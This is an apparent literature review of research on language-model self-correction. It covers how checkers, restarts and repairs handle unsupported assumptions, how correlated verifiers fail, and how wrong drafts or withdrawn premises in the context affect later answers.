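Suppose a model has drafted an answer that assumes there are five jars. If the checker passes the draft, the assumption reaches the user, regardless of how the system would have handled an objection.

Even after the checker objects, the assumption can return in two ways. The model can reread "5 jars" in the text and build on it, or whatever in the model produced the 5 can produce it again. The three responses to an objection differ in which of these they prevent.

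| Response | Return through the text | Return through the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Closed | Closed | No answer |
| Repair | Open | Open | May spoil a right draft |
| Restart | Closed, unless notes carry the assumption over | Open | Loses the good parts of the draft |

The strong form of the claim that a later check comes too late is false when the check is a filter. The unsupported assumption shaped the draft, but nobody receives a draft that the filter rejects. The only harm in checking late is the wasted effort of writing that draft.

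A repair leaves both routes open and relies on the objection to outweigh them. "There is a mistake, try again" gives the model little to work with, while "the question doesn't give the number of jars" identifies the problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, give a formula for accuracy after t rounds of self-correction:

$$\text{Acc}_t = \text{Upp} - \alpha^t\,(\text{Upp} - \text{Acc}_0)$$

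Acc₀ is the accuracy of the first drafts, Upp is the level that accuracy approaches, and α sets how quickly it gets there. Accuracy follows this form if, for example, every round corrects a constant share c of the wrong answers and makes a constant share d of the right ones wrong. It then approaches c/(c + d). If c is 20% and d is 5%, accuracy approaches 80%, whether it starts at 38% or 95%.

In the simple process, the quality of the first draft eventually stops mattering, which seems to count against the argument that a later check comes too late. But the process applies the same rates to every question. If the model fixes only 2% of the wrong answers that rest on a particular assumption, and still spoils 5% of the right ones, accuracy on those questions approaches 29%. The strong claim could therefore hold for those questions even while average accuracy rises.

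Revising an answer can also make it worse. Hu's *One Axis, No Brake* considers models that change their answers under pressure from other models, and points out that a revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right. Blocking the harmful revisions would therefore require identifying which original answers were right, and being able to do that would make a checker largely unnecessary.

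Restarting without the draft prevents its text from directly influencing the new answer. A restart can even reproduce the last step of Audit-of-Understanding. Suppose the checker lists the premises that the draft used, labels the number of jars MISSING, and deletes the draft. If the model then answers from the question and the labelled list, it reads the same kind of prompt that Abdaljalil and colleagues give it. The list might be better than theirs, because it comes from an actual attempt rather than a guess about what an attempt will need. But the checker has to read the draft to compile the list, and the draft may mislead it.

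### Two checkers with the same timing

A worked example separates the effect of a check's timing from the effect of the checker's quality. Suppose 60 of 100 drafts rest on an assumption A, and 10% of those are right. Of the other 40, 80% are right, so 38 drafts are right in total.

Two checkers read the finished drafts. Both accept 90% of the right drafts and 20% of the wrong drafts that don't rest on assumption A. Of the wrong drafts that do rest on A, the checker that shares the assumption accepts 90%, and the other accepts 20%.

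| | All drafts | Accepted by the checker without A | Accepted by the checker that shares A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest on A, right | 6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Rest on A, wrong | 54 | 10.8 | 48.6 |
| Others, right | 32 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Others, wrong | 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Total | 100 | 46.6 | 84.4 |
| Share that are right | 38% | 73% | 41% |
| Share that rest on A | 60% | 35% | 64% |

Both checks come equally late, so timing can't explain why the checker that shares A barely changes accuracy while the other nearly doubles it. The checker that shares A also leaves a larger share of answers resting on A than before the check. Even the better checker has a weakness, because 10.8 of the 12.4 wrong answers it accepts rest on A.

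By the formula in *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the rate at which it accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Here the odds start at 38 to 62. For the checker without A, the multiplier is 90/20, or 4.5. The checker that shares A accepts 50.2 of the 62 wrong drafts, or 81%, so its multiplier is only 1.1.

The 81% figure is specific to this writer. On a test set where few errors rest on A, the same checker would accept little more than 20% of wrong answers and look almost as good as the other checker. Han therefore argues that false acceptance must be measured on the writer's own errors (*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, 2026).

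There is some evidence that real checkers share the writer's errors. *Verification Mirage* had six models judge wrong answers to medical image questions, each in a fresh context and with the writer's identity hidden. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each writer's errors were. Because the writer's identity was hidden, the models could not simply have been favoring a named author, so habits shared by writer and checker seem the more likely explanation.

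### More checks and more attempts

Aksu shows that adding more checks to a weak one works very well when the checks fail independently, because each check multiplies the odds that the answer is correct. In one of the paper's examples, five checks that each multiply the odds by 4 raise accuracy from 55% to 99.9%.

Repeated checking works badly when the checks tend to miss the same errors. The checker that shares A accepts right answers and wrong answers based on A at the same 90% rate, so further rounds remove the same proportion of each. Accuracy among the accepted answers can't exceed 38/(38 + 54), or 41.3%, however many times the checker runs.

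Han works out the general case. Errors that survive several checks tend to be the ones that fool the checker, so each further check removes fewer of them. Suppose half the drafts are right, the checker accepts 30% of wrong answers on average and never rejects a right one, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After ten checks, 1.8% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the verdicts were independent, the figure would be about 3,000 times lower. If the checker also rejects some right answers, extra checks can eventually lower accuracy. Han tested the theory only on simulated data. Brilliant (2026) similarly concludes in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* that when a model repeatedly criticizes its own answer, its growing confidence may reflect a shared blind spot rather than new evidence.

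In practice, judges do seem to make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote lowers the best achievable accuracy if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. The paper found this effect on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

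More attempts run into a similar limit. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. If a system restarts up to N times and returns the first accepted answer, its chance of returning a right one is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

With the checker that doesn't share A, a is 0.342 and s is 0.466. The chance of a right answer is 34% with one attempt, 52% with two and 70% with five, and it levels off at 73%.

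In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found such ceilings in programming tasks, where a fixed set of tests served as the checker. Restarting gave the model more chances to pass but did not make the tests stricter. Weaker models' passing programs were also more likely to be wrong, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of restarts. When the researchers penalized wrong programs instead of treating them only as missed successes, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

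The 73% ceiling depends on every new draft having an independent 40% chance of avoiding A. That is optimistic if the question itself leads the model to assume A. Suppose instead that 60 of 100 questions lead to A in every draft and the other 40 never do, with the same accuracies as before. Restarting until the checker accepts a draft then gives 58 right answers and 42 wrong ones. A filter with one draft per question would give 34 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Restarting adds 24 right answers and 30 wrong ones because the model keeps redrafting answers to questions that the filter would have left unanswered.

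Iyengar's data show that real questions can vary widely in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems in a maths benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same ones.

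### Why a model can sometimes catch its own mistake

These calculations take the checker's error rates as given. Research on the generation-verification gap examines why a model might be better at judging answers than at writing them.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as the gain in average quality from keeping, or giving more weight to, the answers that the checker scores highly:

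$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here f is the writer, g is the checker, û is the checker's score, w turns the score into a weight, and J is average quality. In the worked example, the gap is 35 points for the checker without A and 2.5 points for the checker with A. The gap is positive whenever better answers to each question get higher weights. A separate checking step doesn't ensure that they do. In the experiments, which included maths problems, very small models gained nothing from almost any way of checking their own answers. When the writer and checker were different models, the gap grew as the checker improved and shrank as the writer improved.

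In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain how a model can gain from checking itself without any new information. Finding the response to which a model assigns the highest probability can be very hard, because there are so many possible responses, but scoring a given response is easy. In their experiments, generating 50 responses and keeping the most probable one often improved accuracy. This won't help if the model assigns a high probability to the unsupported assumption. If five jars is the most likely number according to the model, it will tend to give high scores to answers that assume five jars, and selecting by that score would make the assumption more common.

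In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish several kinds of gap between checking an answer and producing one. In a computational gap, checking a solution takes less work than finding it. In a factual gap, a model recognises a fact that it can't yet recall. In an aesthetic gap, someone can prefer better writing than they can produce. To study the factual gap, they taught invented facts to eight open models. All the models learned to verify a fact before they could state it, and their ability to verify facts also declined less than their ability to state them when they were then trained on unrelated material.

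Verification was less reliable after a fact changed. When the researchers retrained the models with a new answer, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one as correct. Such a model, used as a checker, would pass a draft based on the outdated fact, even though it would no longer write that fact itself.

The example of Lani's jars doesn't fit any of these kinds of gap. Aksu proves that a series of checkers reading the same evidence can't do better than the best decision based on that evidence. A checker that reads only the question and the draft therefore can't determine whether 11 is right, and neither can an audit done before the draft is written.

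But a checker needs only the question to see that the 5 has no source, and it can read the question after the draft is written as easily as before. In principle, then, a late check can catch the assumption just as well as an early check can, provided the checker doesn't make the same assumption.

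## Experiments that put a wrong draft or a withdrawn premise in the context

Catching an unsupported assumption doesn't by itself produce a better answer. When the model revises its answer, the old draft is still in its context and may lead it to repeat the mistake. Researchers can test for this by putting a wrong draft in the context and comparing the results with attempts that start from the question alone, or by withdrawing a premise after the model has answered.

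### False claims that models could recognise

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions, such as whether 9677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 answered no and added that 13 × 745 = 9677. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. Across 1,500 questions about primes, US senators and flight connections, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims it had used to defend its wrong answers when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern hallucination snowballing.

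Both models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before showing any working, so they then had to justify what was in effect a guess. Telling them to think step by step first eliminated the errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But about 95% of the remaining wrong answers still contained a claim that the model could reject when asked about it separately.

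As with the politicians' birthplaces in Chain-of-Verification, the models often had the knowledge they needed. The experiment can't show what a check within the same conversation would have done, because the models couldn't see the original answer in the second session. It also tested only false claims, so a habit of answering no would have raised the scores.

### Wrong drafts in front of reasoning models

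Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, ran a more direct test on 11 reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The eight tasks were four sets of competition maths problems, two sets of multiple-choice questions, a test of reasoning about computer programs, and an arithmetic puzzle. Each model first solved the problems with no drafts in the prompt. It then solved them with one or two wrong drafts in the prompt, along with instructions to go through each draft step by step, give a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect", and write a solution. The model could reuse sound ideas from the drafts. It answered every problem 16 times in each condition.

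The table shows the percentage of correct answers on problems from two 2025 maths competitions, AIME and HMMT. The bottom four models are open, meaning anyone can download them.

| Model | AIME, clean slate | AIME, one wrong draft | AIME, two | HMMT, clean slate | HMMT, one wrong draft | HMMT, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
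| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on the maths tasks, and GPT-OSS-20B lost almost two-thirds of its right answers on AIME. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, lost much less.

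The results for those two models are also less certain. Only 13 AIME problems met the researchers' criteria, so GPT-5's fall from 87.5% to 81.7% is a difference of 12 answers out of 208, which a single problem could account for. On the 2024 HMMT problems, GPT-5 did slightly better with a wrong draft than without one. Six of Gemini 3 Pro's 12 scores match Gemini 2.5 Pro's to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

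The choice of material probably makes the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems on which three strong open models together produced at least two right and two wrong answers, and they took the drafts from those same models. Some of the tested models therefore sometimes read their own drafts, but GPT-5, the Gemini models and GPT-OSS-20B read only drafts by other models. The drafts' final answers were wrong for various reasons, and Cheng and colleagues didn't look specifically for drafts that rested on an unsupported assumption. All the problems had answers.

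In a separate trial, GPT-OSS-20B revised its own attempts over several rounds, whether they were right or wrong, and its accuracy gradually fell. When it instead wrote independent solutions and the researchers took a majority vote, accuracy rose steadily with the number of solutions.

Other experiments have found larger falls in performance in leading models that were not told to check anything. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers in the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. They report that performance fell by 38% on spatial-reasoning problems and 40% on programming problems, even for strong models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

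Some evidence suggests that errors in the context don't always make a model less accurate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong. They counted a new total as right if the model had added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at the hundredth turn still fell as the share of wrong totals rose, and larger models were no less affected, but models that wrote out their thinking first were unaffected.

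That seems to conflict with the results for reasoning models in *Contextual Drag*. The difference may be due to task difficulty. Each turn in the running-total task needs one lookup and one addition, which a model can easily do from scratch, whereas Cheng and colleagues chose problems that capable models often get wrong.

### How much of the drop comes from missed errors

A model that approves a wrong draft will usually repeat its answer. That is a false acceptance, and says nothing about whether a draft's influence survives detection. Cheng and colleagues ran some further comparisons that help to separate the two. These are the results on AIME 2025 with one wrong draft:

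| Model | Clean slate | Draft, no instruction to check it | Draft, with instruction to check it | Draft labelled wrong | Cases where the model rejected the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 46.6 | 18.8 | 17.7 | 43.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 34.1 | 70.9 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.8 | 46.6 | 52.4 | 56.2 | 83.1 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 71.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 34.1 | 31.3 | 46.9 | 53.7 |

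GPT-OSS-20B's collapse depends heavily on the instruction to check the draft. Without that instruction, the model scored 46.6% with a wrong draft, only about 5 points below its clean-slate score. On HMMT 2025, the wrong draft alone lowered the score more, from 58.6% to 42.3%, and adding the instruction to check lowered it to 20.5%. The instruction isn't always harmful, since the model scored 73.6% on AIME when it had to check a correct draft. Cheng and colleagues note that checking makes responses longer, which can itself hurt performance. The model may also put less work into a new solution after a long check, but the experiments don't test this.

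The trial with labelled drafts rules out false acceptance, because the prompt repeatedly states that the draft's final answer is incorrect, tells the model to give the verdict "Incorrect", and warns it not to copy the answer. If missed errors were the whole problem, scores should return to the clean-slate level. The Nemotron and Qwen models recovered part of the loss, and Nemotron-32B recovered most of it on several tasks. GPT-OSS-20B didn't recover on AIME, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it. For these two models, something other than a missed error was lowering the score. The cause could be the draft itself or the work of checking it, since every trial that labelled the draft also asked for a check.

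The label is also weak criticism, since it doesn't show where the draft went wrong. It was more useful on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where five of six models did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. Presumably, ruling out one option makes the question easier.

The last column of the table comes closest to testing whether a wrong draft still affects a model's answer after the model has rejected it. It includes only responses in which the model judged the draft "Incorrect". Both Nemotron models did better in these cases than from a clean slate, so most of their original loss came from failing to reject the draft. GPT-OSS-20B still did worse. Its gap was larger on the other three maths sets, where it scored about 23 points below the clean-slate level after correctly rejecting the draft. Across six models and eight tasks, accuracy after a correct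 rejection was above the clean-slate level in 21 of 48 comparisons.

These comparisons make the models look better than they are, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, because they include only responses in which the check succeeded. A model is probably more likely to reject a wrong draft when the problem is easy for it. The losses are therefore strong evidence that detecting a wrong draft isn't always enough, while the gains are weaker evidence that it sometimes is.

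### Staying close to the rejected draft

A wrong draft could lower accuracy just by distracting the model, so Cheng and colleagues tested whether the new answer resembles the old one. They used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four whole numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24.

With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, a draft might be (1 + 2 × 3) × 4, which equals 28. An expression like this forms a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one into the other. Changing the first multiplication sign to a plus gives (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 = 24, which is one edit from the draft. Another solution, (1 + 3) × (2 + 4) = 24, has a different structure and takes several edits to reach.

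The researchers found that solutions the model wrote after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions it wrote without seeing a draft. This held even when the prompt labelled the draft wrong, and generally also when the model itself had rejected the draft. Removing the prompt's permission to reuse sound ideas made little difference, so the models weren't just following that instruction.

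A short distance between the draft and the solution isn't necessarily bad. In the example above, the closest solution is correct, and changing one sign is a sensible way to repair the draft. After rejecting the draft, several models did about as well at the game as they did without one, even though their solutions still resembled it. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, scored 79.0% after rejecting the draft and 78.5% without one. A rejected draft can evidently still influence the form of an answer without making it wrong.

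Cheng and colleagues compare contextual drag to anchoring in people, which they trace to 1974 work by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They say that information can keep affecting people's decisions even after someone explicitly discredits it, and that slow, deliberate thinking helps. Long written reasoning, which might be expected to help models in the same way, did not remove contextual drag. The outcomes are similar, but the comparison doesn't show that the causes are.

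*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) gives examples of a passage influencing a model's ordinary decisions despite the model's own caveats. The researchers gave a model a passage before asking for a recommendation, then examined 48 of its chains of reasoning. The model used the passage to support its recommendation in all 48, and in 25 it continued to do so after explicitly qualifying what the passage showed. In one, it had to recommend either publishing after one proofread or doing a second. It noted that the passage showed a correlation, not a rule, then used a favourable example from the passage to justify publishing. In another, it asserted that the organisation in the question belonged to the same system as the anonymous organisations in the passage. Neither text gave this link, so the model made an unsupported assumption in order to use the passage.

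### Taking the draft out of the context

If the text of an earlier attempt is the problem, removing it should help. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this with rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. They looked for points where a model had settled on a candidate answer and then noticed that the answer conflicted with a clue. From each point, they had the model continue with either its earlier reasoning still in its context or only the puzzle and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict.

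Of 60 puzzles on which Qwen 3.7 Plus had a wrong candidate, it kept that candidate on 34 when it could see its earlier reasoning and on 15 when it couldn't. Qwen 3.8 Max kept its wrong candidate on 21 of 44 puzzles with the reasoning visible and on 4 without it. Right answers rose much less, from 6 to 11 for the first model and from 5 to 7 for the second, so a model that dropped its wrong answer usually gave another wrong one. Removing the earlier reasoning blocked one of the two ways an error can return, but it didn't supply the insight needed to solve the puzzle. It also caused more errors on puzzles where the candidate had been right.

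These tests were small and exploratory, and the summary itself may have affected the answers. When Qwen 3.7 Plus made three separate attempts at each of the 60 puzzles without seeing the earlier reasoning, at least one attempt was correct for 16 puzzles, twice as many as when it could see the reasoning. The model then picked a correct attempt for only 10 of those 16.

Cheng and colleagues tried two methods for keeping the useful parts of a wrong draft. In the first, the model rewrites the draft before solving the problem. In the second, it plans a strategy from the question alone, extracts only the steps of the draft that seem correct and fit the plan, and then solves the problem with those steps in its context. They call the second method "Filter", although it edits the draft and doesn't withhold an answer.

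Extracting the useful steps beat leaving the draft untouched in all 48 comparisons where the final prompt was otherwise the same. On the GPQA science questions, extraction raised Nemotron-32B's score from 39.4% to 68.5%, slightly above its clean-slate score of 66.8%, while rewriting the draft raised it only to 48.2%. Rewriting did better in maths, and with GPT-OSS-120B it beat the clean-slate score on all four competitions.

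The clean-slate score is also roughly what a restart would achieve. Extracting the useful steps beat that score in only 19 of the 48 comparisons, even though it takes three rounds of generation and a restart takes one. A restart is often the better choice when the draft is already known to be wrong.

The last remedy trains a model to restart its reasoning while the draft is still in the context. Cheng and colleagues made 80,000 training examples for GPT-OSS-20B, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. For a wrong draft, the example contained a check that ended in "Incorrect", followed by a solution the model had written without seeing the draft. For a correct draft, the example ended by reusing the draft's answer.

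Training helped when the draft was wrong, but lowered accuracy when it was right:

| Problems | Wrong draft, before training | Wrong draft, after training | Right draft, before training | Right draft, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 73.1 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 70.3 | 44.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 76.8 | 49.1 |

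On AIME 2024 the gain and the loss are nearly equal, so the training would help overall if at most slightly more than half of the drafts were right. On the other three sets, it would help overall only if more than 80% of the drafts were wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only right final answers, gave gains of 2 to 5 points when the draft was wrong. Nam and colleagues report larger improvements from reinforcement learning when the training conversations contained mistakes.

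### Withdrawing a premise after the answer

A wrong draft tests whether a model can move away from a bad answer. Responding to a checker's objection to an assumption is a more specific task, because the answer may still be right for another reason. Suppose the draft about Lani's cookies assumed 5 jars and gave 11 cookies per jar, but the question also included a photo caption stating that each jar held 11. The checker would be right to object to the assumed 5 jars, but the answer should still be 11.

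Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, built tests around this distinction. In the simplest, a model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the candidate with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In another version, A scores 9 and B scores 7, so the answer should change to A after the withdrawal.

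The other tests follow the same plan. In bAbI, the model uses reports of a person's movements to work out where they are. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides whether a statement follows from a set of premises. The original evidence and the model's first answer stay in the conversation. The table shows average accuracy for ten open models when they answered immediately and when they wrote a short reason before answering.

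| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stand | Answer should change | Should stand, with a reason | Should change, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

On the candidate task and FOLIO, models did worse when the correct answer stayed the same than when it changed. They often dropped a right answer because one of the reasons for it had been withdrawn. This suggests that clinging to their first answer was not the main problem.

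In one case, candidate S lost priority but still had the highest score, 837. Two Gemma models correctly stated in their written reasons that the highest scorer should now win, but then chose X, who had 774. They had treated the withdrawal of S's priority as the removal of S. The same mistake gives the right answer whenever S isn't the highest scorer, so the 93.1% in the table overstates how often the models compared the scores again. Similarly, the right answer in FOLIO always changes to "Unknown", so a model that responds "Unknown" to any withdrawal will get all of those cases right.

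On bAbI and ProofWriter, the models also often failed to reach the new answer when the answer should have changed. Some of these failures may be clinging to the old answer, but not every wrong answer was the old one. In one ProofWriter case, the original answer was "True" and the correct new answer was "Unknown". Qwen3-32B correctly noted that the statement could no longer be derived, but then answered "False".

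In all these failures, the models don't work out the answer again from the remaining evidence. They either keep the old answer or drop it, and each shortcut works in only some cases. This complicates the claim that an unsupported assumption keeps influencing the answer after a check, because an objection can also have too much influence and lead the model to reject a well-supported conclusion along with the premise.

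Models differed widely around these averages. When the answer on the candidate task should stand, accuracy ranged from 0.2% for OLMo-3-7B to 97.8% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-14B, from the same family as Qwen3-32B, scored only 17.1%, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.1%. All ten models are small by current standards. The withdrawn premises also differ from assumptions a model invents, because the question supplied them and the user then explicitly took them back. The tests therefore measure how models respond to an objection, not whether they would have raised it themselves.

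Park and colleagues also tested whether the text of the previous answer was responsible. They blocked the model's access to that text at the last position in the prompt, where the model begins its new answer. On the candidate task, when the previous answer should stand, this changed average accuracy by less than a point, while blocking access to the evidence lowered it by 12.3 points. The previous answer seems to have had little influence on the model in this task, although the model could still have picked up information about it through other positions.

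Telling the models to think again made little difference. With five of the models, a prompt to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points when the answer should stand and 1.9 points when it should change. A prompt to verify the previous answer raised accuracy by 0.8 points in the first case and lowered it by 1.7 in the second.

Training on examples of withdrawal worked much better. On the task the models trained on, it raised average accuracy by 32 to 53 points when the answer should stand and by 2 to 45 points when the answer should change. But models trained only on choosing candidates gained just 2 to 6 points on the other tasks when the answer should stand, and got slightly worse at FOLIO when it should change. Much of what they learned may have been specific to choosing candidates.

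## Experiments that change whose draft it is and what the checker sees

A model may pass its own wrong draft because of shared context, meaning that the draft or the conversation that produced it sways the check. It may also do so because of shared ignorance, meaning that a missing fact or mistaken habit affects the check just as it affected the draft. Opening a new session with the same model would easily remove the shared context but not the shared ignorance, which calls for a different checker or better evidence.

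Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by keeping an error the same while changing either who appears to have made it or what else the checker can read.

### The same mistake in two places

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, with hidden markers showing whether the user or the model wrote each one. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses these markers to present the same mistake in two ways. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's own turn already contains "The answer is 3." The model can continue from there, but in Tsui's example it ended its turn without writing more. In the other condition, the user's message contains both the question and "The answer is 3", and the model replies in a new turn. In Tsui's example, it explained that the answer is 2.

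Tsui's blind-spot ratio compares how often the model reaches the right final answer in each condition:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

On 286 trivial questions like this one, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, answered correctly 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own turn. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57.2%.

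The main test covered 14 open models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer. Besides the trivial questions, it used 1,313 school maths solutions in which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with errors taken from a language model's real solutions. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. These models could correct many of the errors when a user seemed to have made them, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

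A model can have a high blind-spot ratio and still usually fail when the error is in the user's message. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 18.1% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 2.0% of the time when it was in the model's own draft, which is a blind spot of 89%.

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's turn, and the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. On the school maths problems, average accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% that the models reached when the error was in the user's message. The mistake was still in the model's own turn, so the models had missed most of these corrections because they hadn't started to reconsider, not because they were rereading the error.

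Tsui traces this blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for training chat models, the median example contains no correction markers, such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, even though almost none of the examples were about maths. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure is a poor guide to the many recent models that reason at length before answering.

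Tsui also found that two small models represent an error differently depending on whether it is in the model's own turn or the user's message. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Tsui computed the average difference in these numbers between the two cases, then subtracted a multiple of it while the model processed its own mistake. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the school maths problems from 1.9% to 31.4% without changing the text, while a random change of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. Adding "Wait" hardly shifted the numbers in the direction Tsui had computed, so it seems to work in some other way.

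This design differs from post-hoc verification. Nobody asks the model to check an error in its own turn, and it only has the chance to keep writing, whereas it has to respond to an error in the user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. A user who asks a chatbot to review its answer also starts a new turn, and may get much of the same benefit without hiding who wrote the draft.

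### Errors the model really made

Tsui also took errors that three small open models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, since a model that detected a mistake but couldn't work out the right answer would count as failing. Still, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the errors planted in school maths solutions, but only 6.4% of its own errors on a collection of maths problems that includes olympiad questions. The harder problems explain part of the difference, though leaving out the two olympiad-level sets raises the second figure only to 12.5%, based on 64 problems. About nine in ten of the models' own errors remained uncorrected when they were presented as someone else's,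 as one would expect if the models lacked the knowledge to correct them.

### A new session for the review

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the obvious remedy for shared context. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 documents (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. One error made a function that counts business days include Saturdays. Another credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created. The same model then reviewed each document three times under each of four conditions.

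| Review | What the model could read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The document | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| New session with the request | The document and the original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

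Reviewing in a new session scored clearly higher than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single review in the same session was small and could easily be chance (p = 0.26), so it is hard to attribute the second review's low score to the shared session. Reviewing a document again with the first review visible may itself be unhelpful, and no condition tested this in a new session.

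In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that the new session beat all three alternatives. Song withdrew two of these claims in the revised version, keeping only the advantage over a second review in the same session. The other two advantages had come from the first of the three runs. Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review, because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, so nobody could confirm that they were the model's unedited output. Including that run would make all three advantages statistically significant.

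The review language also changed, from Korean in the original session to English in the new ones, and the scoring program matched the model's comments against Korean descriptions of the errors. This could have raised or lowered the scores.

Perhaps the most telling result is that every review found few of the errors. Even in a new session, with no history to mislead it, the model found only 27% of them, although it had planted them on purpose and so presumably had the knowledge to recognise them. Some of the misses may be due to the scoring program, but a general request to look for problems also seems to be a weak way of finding particular ones.

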